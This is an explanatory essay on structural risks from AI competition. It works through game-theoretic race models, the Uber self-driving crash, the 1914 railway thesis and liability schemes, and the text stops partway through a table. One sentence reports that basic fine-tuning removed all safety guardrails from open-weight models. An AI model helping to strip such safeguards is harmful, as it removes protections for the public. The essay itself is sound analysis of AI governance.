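# Structural risks from AI development: how competition and the spread of the technology can harm international security

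## What makes a risk structural

A structural risk is a danger that comes from the incentives and environment in which people, companies and states act, and would stay much the same if any one of them behaved differently. Climate change is the usual comparison, because no single power station causes it and closing one barely slows it. Researchers apply the same idea to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies hurry because their rivals do, and where a new capability tends to reach people its inventors did not intend it for.

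An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model does its task well. Training the best models takes so much compute (processing power) that only a few organisations can afford it. Frontier developers are those that build models at or near the highest level of capability. Most are companies, though a state project would also count. Running a finished model takes far less compute, and anyone who has the weights can do it without the developer. Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone may download, run and alter these open-weight models.

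AI is also a general-purpose technology. Like electricity or computing, it spreads across the economy and keeps improving as its uses multiply. It is dual-use as well, meaning that the same capability serves peaceful and harmful ends. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) describes how researchers deliberately redirected a drug-discovery system toward chemical weapons, and it produced thousands of candidate variants in under six hours.

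### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk long divided it into accidents and misuse. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a system. Misuse meant the unethical use of AI, such as faking a video to disrupt an election.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both headings pick out only the last step in the chain of causes, the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it. Each therefore suggests a remedy aimed at a single agent, either making the engineer more careful or keeping the tool away from the criminal. They argued that this often will not help much, because the danger would stay about as great even if that agent acted differently. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why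 the slope got so steep than who set it off. One way to test whether a risk is structural is therefore to estimate how much of the danger would remain if one party started to behave well.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI and the environment in which people make decisions can each influence the other. Their main example of AI changing that environment is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being sure that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. If AI became good enough at processing sensor data to find submarines and missiles that used to be safe in hiding, a government that feared for its arsenal would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself threaten another. It could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or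 even taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen".

The environment, in turn, changes how people build and use AI. Engineers under commercial pressure trade safety for performance, and military planners are tempted to do the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed".

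### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War to show that a technology can do great damage while working exactly as intended. On one well-known reading, Europe's railways helped to cause the war. Armies travelled by train on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and one that waited while its neighbour mobilised risked being late for the war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor made the strongest version of this claim, writing that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). According to the National Archives in Britain, Russia was the only great power that had ever mobilised before, yet the strategists all held to a rule of "no improvisation" and were bound by plans they had never tried.

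Many historians don't accept this. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) re-examined the question in *New Light on 1914?* and also disagreed among themselves. Trachtenberg doubts that military machinery overwhelmed a diplomacy that would otherwise have worked. He finds that the continental powers gave remarkably little thought to the terms of a settlement. He also argues that the move towards war can't be separated from the search for a way to avoid it, because the danger of war put pressure on governments to compromise. He does see similar fears in Berlin, St Petersburg and Paris, where each government thought it might be better to fight sooner than later. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker reply that the similarity is superficial. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to become too strong, while France and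 Russia mobilised because they saw that war was coming anyway.

The result of the one-agent test depends on which historian is right. If Taylor was right, a wiser Kaiser would have faced the same timetables and probably the same war. If Copeland is right, however, a different choice in Berlin would have prevented the war, so it was not structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, regardless of the railways' role. On Trachtenberg's reading, the structure was one of shifting power and mutual fear, and the railways matter much less. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that scholars still debate the importance of the railways. The case is more useful as an illustration of how a technology could narrow leaders' choices than as proof that one did.

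### The Uber crash of 2018

Zwetsloot and Dafoe take their example of pressure acting on AI from March 2018, when a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. By their account, the car detected her early enough to stop, but Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

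The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, finished its inquiry nine months after they wrote. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more complicated account. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for a full second because Uber had built in a delay out of concern about false alarms.

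Volvo, which made the car, had also fitted a separate emergency braking system, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber's early explanation was that it wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Uber and Volvo later told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. In a simulation that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

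The documented reasons for switching off the brake are partly technical, but they don't rule out commercial pressure. Uber made Volvo's system available alongside its own after the crash, which suggests that the obstacle could always have been overcome. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019).

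Whether the crash passes the one-agent test depends on who counts as the agent, which the test leaves open. If the agent is Uber, the crash mostly fails, because a more careful Uber would very likely have prevented this death, and the company later corrected several of the faults on its own. But it could easily pass if the agent is a single engineer on the team, since a colleague under the same pressure might have made the same choice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends this idea to the whole industry, arguing that organisations that build AI may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, and can complete every safety process while they do. The paper reasons from three earlier technological disasters, so its claim about AI companies is a hypothesis.

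### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how a danger can remain even when one party is careful. Two frontier developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. They split the market evenly if they make the same choice, but if only one is fast, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A disaster costs each of them 100, whoever causes it. The probability of a disaster is 2 per cent if both are careful, 18 per cent if only one is fast and 20 per cent if both are fast. These numbers are invented, whereas those in formal models of AI races are derived from explicit assumptions about speed and risk.

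Each developer's payoff is its share of the market minus its expected loss from a disaster. If both are careful, each payoff is 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 48.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 48, B gets 48; danger 2% | A gets −8, B gets 72; danger 18% |
| **A is fast** | A gets 72, B gets −8; danger 18% | A gets 30, B gets 30; danger 20% |

If B is careful, A gets 72 by being fast and 48 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 30 by being fast and loses 8 by being careful. A does better by being fast in both cases, and so does B, so they end up in the bottom right corner with 30 each. That corner is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer the top left corner, where they get 48 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party's best choice leads to a result they all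 like less than mutual restraint.

The test starts from the bottom right. If A alone changes course, it goes from a gain of 30 to a loss of 8, and the danger falls only from 20 per cent to 18. If both change together, the danger falls to 2 per cent and both are better off. Jervis taught the prisoner's dilemma on the first day of his introductory class in world politics, and he recalled that a student would sometimes ask the structural question, "Who put the people in this situation?"

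The table also leaves out losses to the rest of the world. Suppose a disaster would cause them a loss of 1,000. Their expected loss is 20 when both developers are careful and 200 when both are fast, but neither developer counts it when choosing. Economists call such a loss, which falls on people who have no part in the decision, an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem in the real industry, where many potential harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent them.

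Suppose next that a court could charge the outsiders' expected loss to whichever developer was fast, and split the charge if both were. Being fast would then yield 72 − 180 = −108 against a careful rival and 30 − 100 = −70 against a fast one. Being careful would be the better choice in both cases, even though the developers are no wiser or kinder than before.

The result depends more than it seems to on the assumption that one fast developer alone produces a danger of 18 per cent. If that figure were 11 per cent, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but A's change of heart would cut the danger almost in half.

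A prisoner's dilemma therefore makes a risk structural only if one reckless party can do nearly as much damage as two, or if a third developer will replace the one that slowed down. Not every contest has payoffs like these. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all stop competition from reducing safety.

### Does the term exclude anything?

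Incentives play a part in almost any harm, whether a burglar or a tired engineer causes it. If "structural" meant only that, it would apply to almost every risk and wouldn't help to classify them.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, addressed this problem by treating structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. They think it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help, but little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They still found it useful to separate AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause, such as a nuclear war that begins because AI made submarines easier to find. In the discussion below the post, one of them later called the categories mostly a confusing abstraction, and wrote that things go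 wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture.

David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is structural, like climate change. He objects to the older terms because "accident" suggests to him that nobody could have seen the harm coming, and "misuse" suggests a villain. He instead expects fairly ordinary, somewhat selfish people to accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

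Several readers defended the old words. Steven Byrnes noted that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame while calling it an accident, and he wanted some way to separate disasters that a system's builders intended from those they didn't. To Rohin Shah, "structural" was the word that sounded as if no person or organisation was in the wrong, and Krueger agreed that this was a good point. It applies to the game above, where the payoffs explain why both developers go fast, but both still chose to do so.

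Unlike Clarke and Whittlestone, Kilian builds a classification. His first class covers structural causes that precede an AI hazard, as when a race pushes a company to release an untested model. The second covers cases where the AI system comes first and society changes in response, and his example is social media algorithms and political polarisation. The third covers harmful feedback loops, in which companies' commercial rivalry and governments' security fears intensify each other. The loops are a useful addition because a table of fixed payoffs cannot show payoffs getting worse with each round. The scheme is weaker as a way of sorting risks. Kilian concedes that which cause comes first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and he also says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, which repeats the earlier objection.

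Newer surveys of AI risk disagree about how to classify competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a separate risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls racing an amplifier of other risks, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms and does not start a disaster by itself. The last view seems most accurate. A race harms nobody until somebody releases a faulty model or misreads a rival, so a list that counts both the race and the faulty model may count the same harm twice.

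The objection is right that structural causes are nearly everywhere, but it has less force against the one-agent test, which compares how much danger different changes would remove. In the game, one developer's caution removes 2 percentage points of danger and a change in the rules removes 18. In the Uber case, one company's caution would have removed most of the danger. Training, prosecution or a better design may be enough when one party controls most of the danger. Otherwise, the remedy has to change what several parties do at once, through liability, regulation or agreement. This is hard between states because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what an agreement would need: a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish violations.

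In real cases the percentages are not known, so the comparison will usually be a rough judgement. The result also depends on which agent is considered. For example, a government that can regulate every developer on its territory counts as a single agent, and its behaviour could change the danger a great deal.

### From structure to security

Competition becomes a security problem when fear of falling behind cuts testing short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. A defence ministry with the same fear may then connect an insufficiently tested model to its networks. A flaw in the model may first appear during a crisis, when officers have the least time to tell a fault from an attack.

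Diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond those who first had it, increases the number of people whose restraint matters. A developer cannot recall its model's weights after publishing them. Kilian cites research in which basic fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, removed all the safety guardrails from open models. If such a model gives real help with an attack, the danger remains even if most users are harmless, because one group is enough to carry out the attack.

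Attribution means establishing which party caused an event, well enough to act on the finding. The court in the game could charge the fast developer only because it knew which developer that was. Where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, companies have less reason to invest in preventing them. A government that cannot tell who attacked it must also either let the attack pass, which encourages another, or retaliate and perhaps hit the wrong country.

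Even when everyone knows who did what, no one may be able to control the result. According to Kilian, China's policy of merging civilian and military research deepened American distrust, and the United States responded by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Kilian argues that the restrictions created a black market in those chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own.

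## Why competing developers choose less safety

The game between developers A and B offered only two choices, careful or fast, and its probabilities of disaster were invented. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose any level of safety and calculates how dangerous the race becomes. Several later papers extend its model or dispute it. The model's central result can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

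### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. The winner's AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

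The value of μ determines whether capability or risk-taking decides the race. A team that abandons all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, that gain is small compared with the usual gaps in capability, and the most capable team will probably win anyway. If μ is 0.1, no gap in capability comes close to 1, so the team that takes more risk wins. As μ approaches zero, teams abandon all their precautions.

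A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high without hatred, for example when a company would go bankrupt if it came second.

### How much safety a team gives up

In one case of the model, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, the model is solved for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

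Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon). Its score goes up by ε, and its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI succeeds with probability s. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the rival that wins has chosen the same safety. The difference between the two is se, so the expected gain from the cut is

ε × se/μ.

The cut costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In that case a disaster becomes more likely by ε, and the expected loss is

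ε × 1/n.

If the gain is larger, every team keeps cutting. If the loss is larger, every team would rather put some safety back. They stop where se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

When μ is at least as large as en, the formula gives 1 or more, so the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

In this model, a race with more teams is also more dangerous. A team's gain from reducing safety doesn't depend on the number of teams, n, but its loss shrinks as n grows, because a team with more rivals is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and five teams choose s = 1/5, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

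This outcome is bad for the teams too. With two teams, each expects a payoff of 0.25, since it wins half the time and its AI then works half the time. If both had chosen complete safety, each would expect 0.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of two options.

### Why knowing more can make the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model twice more, with better-informed teams. In the private case, each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's. It then chooses

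s = x/(en − e + 1),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Weak teams therefore take bigger risks than strong ones. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by being reckless on the rare occasions when it does.

In the public case, everybody knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins, but the safety level it chooses depends on its lead over the runner-up, written Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up stays behind as long as the second amount is at least as large, which means s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2. In its revised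 policy, as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the AI company Anthropic similarly promises delay only while it believes its lead is significant.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the risk of disaster in each case. The table uses μ = 1.

| | e = 1, two teams | e = 1, five teams | e = 0.5, two teams | e = 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
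| **Nobody knows any capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| **Everybody knows all of them** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, safety is highest when teams don't know their capabilities. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to allow for winning, in which case its own precautions matter a lot. Once teams learn their capabilities, the weak ones cut safety, which brings their scores closer to those of the strong ones. A strong team can then overtake more rivals with the same small cut in safety, so it cuts too. With two teams and e = 0.5, even a team with the highest possible capability lowers its safety level to 0.67.

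Public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge in the last two columns because it leads teams to cut safety only when they are close together. A leader that can see it is more than 0.5 ahead chooses complete safety. However, the 0 per cent in the third column is exactly on the boundary where μ = en, so increasing enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the risk to 17 per cent.

In the private case, adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety here, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

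Armstrong and colleagues' results about information assume that the highest score wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races between states in which a small lead makes victory more likely but not certain. In this model, races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. States compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads count for a great deal, so Armstrong and colleagues' warning is a poor argument for secrecy in general.

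### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Safety work lowers the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe, but delays its arrival.

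In this model, dividing the same pool of resources among more firms makes each firm shift towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result for uninformed teams, although it comes from how firms divide a budget between safety and speed, not from a score.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from reaching AGI goes from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

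Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that reaches it safely, and that every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe. With few firms, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and reaching AGI is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If more firms enter and the risk rises to 30 per cent, the value falls to 70 − 90 = −20. A firm with no rivals would stop at that level of risk and get zero. A firm with rivals expects to lose 0.3 × 300 = 90 if it stops, because one of them will reach AGI instead. Since −20 is better than −90, it carries on. The critical number of firms in this example is the number that pushes the risk above 25 per cent.

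Competitive pressure could explain why some executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they invest billions in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that such calls may partly serve the firms' own interests, since a rule that binds everyone also relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up. Other explanations also fit the behaviour, including a wish to burden smaller competitors.

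Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In a market with few firms, according to the University of Chicago's account, developers may spend part of the extra money on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in such a market.

The finding that more firms means more danger may depend on the model. Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of its authors, used a different model and found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but that additional players make the race less reckless. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium.

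*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that the effect of adding a developer depends on whether it adds to the industry's total danger at a given speed. If the total stays the same, each developer bears a smaller share of the harm it causes and races harder. If every new developer brings its own danger, each may slow down as the field grows. In this second case, total risk still rises in Gan's worked examples of one to five developers, but Gan presents this as a numerical result, not a general law. The models' results are therefore much more consistent for the change from one developer to two than for the change from three to six.

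### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to try it

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the decision to release an AI system rather than the decision to build one. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe and two periods in which to sell it. A firm that releases immediately learns in the first period whether its product is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't. A firm that waits spends the first period testing its product privately, which catches some unsafe products. The advantage of releasing first is that a firm whose product proves safe keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

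Suppose a firm alone in the market earns 100 per period from a safe product and pays 100 in damages for an unsafe one. Firms that share the market split these amounts. Each product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, so releasing it untested loses money on average. The two products have partly similar faults (a correlation of 0.5), private tests detect every unsafe product, and a successful first mover keeps 90 per cent of the market. If later profits count as much as early ones, Choi and colleagues' formulas give the following expected profits.

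| | Firm 2 tests first | Firm 2 releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 tests first** | 28.7 each | Firm 1 gets 15.6, Firm 2 gets 31.7 |
| **Firm 1 releases at once** | Firm 1 gets 31.7, Firm 2 gets 15.6 | 23.7 each |

Each firm does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both end up with 23.7 instead of the 28.7 they would get if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the first firm to release keeps only 70 per cent of the market, there are two equilibria, because each firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. Fear that the rival will release is then enough to start the race. If the first firm keeps only 60 per cent, both firms test before releasing.

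Firms are more likely to race when their products are similar. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm can expect to face a rival later and has more reason to win customers now. Choi and colleagues point out that many AI products are adaptations of the same few underlying models.

Similarity can also have the opposite effect. If two firms' products share all their faults, each firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens when the other releases. In one example, there is a 60 per cent chance that both products are unsafe, tests catch three quarters of faults, and the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market. If both firms release, each has an expected payoff of 10. If only one releases, it expects 4 and the firm that waits expects 16. If both wait, each expects 6.9. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and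 end up worse off than if both had released.

"Too cautious" here means only that the caution lowers the firms' joint profits. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, the best outcome is for neither firm to release in the first period, unless later benefits weigh very heavily. Their model also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, so it fits a faulty medical chatbot better than an irreversible disaster, where letting a rival release first would protect no one.

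### How far the assumptions hold

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. They assumed this trade-off between safety and speed rather than measuring it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common name "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that safety work takes away from development. Such a tax is plausible when a company holds back a finished model for three months of testing, but less plausible when engineers train a model to follow instructions reliably, because customers want that anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that spending on safety is difficult to separate from spending on product quality.

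If some safety work pays for itself, developers have no reason to cut it when they compete. The race then threatens only the precautions that don't pay for themselves, and models of the race underestimate how much developers will do to prevent ordinary faults. The models' estimates may still be about right for precautions that customers don't notice.

Gan's model shows that developers can still race when extra safety work doesn't have to take resources from research. It follows them from the point where AI automates the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between research, safety and customers, so it can do more safety work by serving customers less. Developers start with 50 per cent of their computing power on research and 5 per cent on safety. When Gan requires 25 per cent for safety, they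 raise research to 75 per cent, the most they can, because better safety makes faster research less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent, but it would have fallen further if they had kept research at 50 per cent.

The size of the winner's prize matters even more. Armstrong and colleagues' model represents it as enmity, and Choi and colleagues' as the first mover's market share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how sharing the prize would reduce the effect of enmity. If the winner has to give half its prize to good causes, and the teams consider a donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 has the effect of an enmity of 0.625. For two uninformed teams with μ = 1, that would reduce the risk of disaster from 50 to 20 per cent.

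Gan varies how strongly arriving early affects who wins the prize. In the baseline, three developers race through the whole period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

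| | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| **Early arrival counts twice as much** | 81% |
| **Baseline race** | 75% |
| **Early arrival counts half as much** | 49% |
| **Early arrival doesn't affect the prize** | 12% |
| **All developers follow the pace that is best for them jointly** | 6% |

Nearly all of the danger seems to come from the contest, but that share depends on the order in which the two pressures are removed. If Gan keeps the contest but makes each developer count all the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it, the risk falls to 33 per cent. The two pressures multiply each other, so removing either one greatly reduces the risk. These results can't be used to judge how decisive the real race is, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to reproduce a race of the assumed speed.

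Choi and colleagues list several reasons to expect an advantage from going first: users supply data that improves a product, a better model helps its owner build the next one, and customers find switching troublesome. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when more data soon stops improving a model. RAND, an American research organisation, warns against treating every lead as permanent, but also against missing the conditions under which an early lead lasts. If leads in AI turn out to be brief, these models of competition exaggerate the pressure to choose less safety. Developers who wrongly believe that the first to finish takes everything would still feel that pressure, because in the models it depends on what developers expect.

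Developers in these models also have little chance to react to one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, and in Gan's, developers fix a share of computing power for the whole race. Choi and colleagues' model has a second period, but the rival cannot use it to punish a reckless release. This matters because in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, and both faster progress in safety and greater danger favour slowing down together.

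### Customers, courts and the comparison with aviation

Aviation is the usual example of an industry in which competition and safety go together. Airlines compete hard on fares, yet flying is still one of the safest ways to travel. A crash is impossible to hide, investigators usually find the cause, and passengers can switch to another airline. The airline and the manufacturer may also have to pay the victims' families. These consequences make it a poor commercial risk for an airline to skimp on maintenance to save money.

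A similar argument applies to much of what can go wrong with AI. A bank, for example, won't keep paying for a model that invents account balances. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, customers in these cases directly punish a low safety level, s, so cutting it no longer helps a team win.

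But customers and courts are only part of the reason aviation is safe. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, so no manufacturer can gain a year on its rivals by skipping the tests. The industry has also learned from its accidents, sometimes slowly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, and regulators grounded the model only after the second crash. An industry can learn this way when each accident does limited damage and leaves evidence.

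Customers can notice a model's mistakes, but not that its developer has raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 2 per cent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that frontier developers neglect such rare and very large risks, although competition makes them careful about others.

Liability could in principle give developers a reason to choose more safety. Choi and colleagues calculate the ideal liability for a single firm with no rivals. Suppose a safe product earns the firm 100 and benefits consumers by another 200, while an unsafe one does 900 of harm. The firm should then pay 300, a third of the harm, because it collects a third of the benefit. If it had to pay the full 900, it would hold back products that are worth releasing.

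With two firms, the same liability rule makes their joint interest match society's, but each still wants to be first, so Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act. Liability also works only if the firm can pay. A company worth 300 billion dollars loses the same amount whether it causes 300 billion dollars of damage or ten times as much, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger damage.

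## When rivals can hold back

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, real developers can speed up or slow down at any time, and they watch each other closely. If a disaster would ruin two rivals, each has a selfish reason to slow down, provided the other does too.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would support pausing if all his rivals were certain to do the same. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). These remarks don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do. But the preference they describe doesn't fit a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer goes fast even if it is sure that its rival will be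 careful.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this kind of preference further in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability existing safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Nothing the firms do affects the threshold.

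There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The danger may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up. Firms can avoid all danger by pacing, which here means moving along the threshold at speed g.

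Each year of racing adds one unit to a firm's capability. Each unit raises the firm's profit at a rate α (alpha) and lowers its rival's at a rate β (beta). Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) a year. With a discount rate of r, the whole stream of future profits is worth

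1/(r − g(α − β))

times this year's profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate of α − β, but each year brings a danger λ (lambda) of losing everything. A 5 per cent yearly danger lowers the value of future profits just as much as raising the discount rate by 5 percentage points would. Racing is therefore worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

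The right-hand side is the extra growth from racing. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race and by 5 per cent when both pace. Both firms prefer pacing if the danger from racing is at least 5 per cent a year. When the danger rises with distance from the threshold, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant yearly danger that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising danger.

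### Where racing and pacing can last

Even if both firms prefer pacing to racing, one might gain by breaking away. Suppose both firms pace, and each will race forever if the other speeds up. A firm that breaks away then gets only the value of a race, so pacing can last whenever both prefer it to racing. If the danger is below 5 per cent, pacing can't last, because either firm can secure at least the value of a race by starting one. Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at the same level of danger, 5 per cent, at which both firms begin to prefer it.

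Racing stops being an equilibrium at a higher level of danger, (1 − g)α. A leader that slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing loses more than if both slowed, because the rival's growing capability keeps reducing the leader's profits. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, a leader slows alone only if the danger is above 15 per cent a year. The table uses these numbers and a discount rate of 15 per cent, and gives values as multiples of current yearly profit.

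| Yearly danger from racing | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
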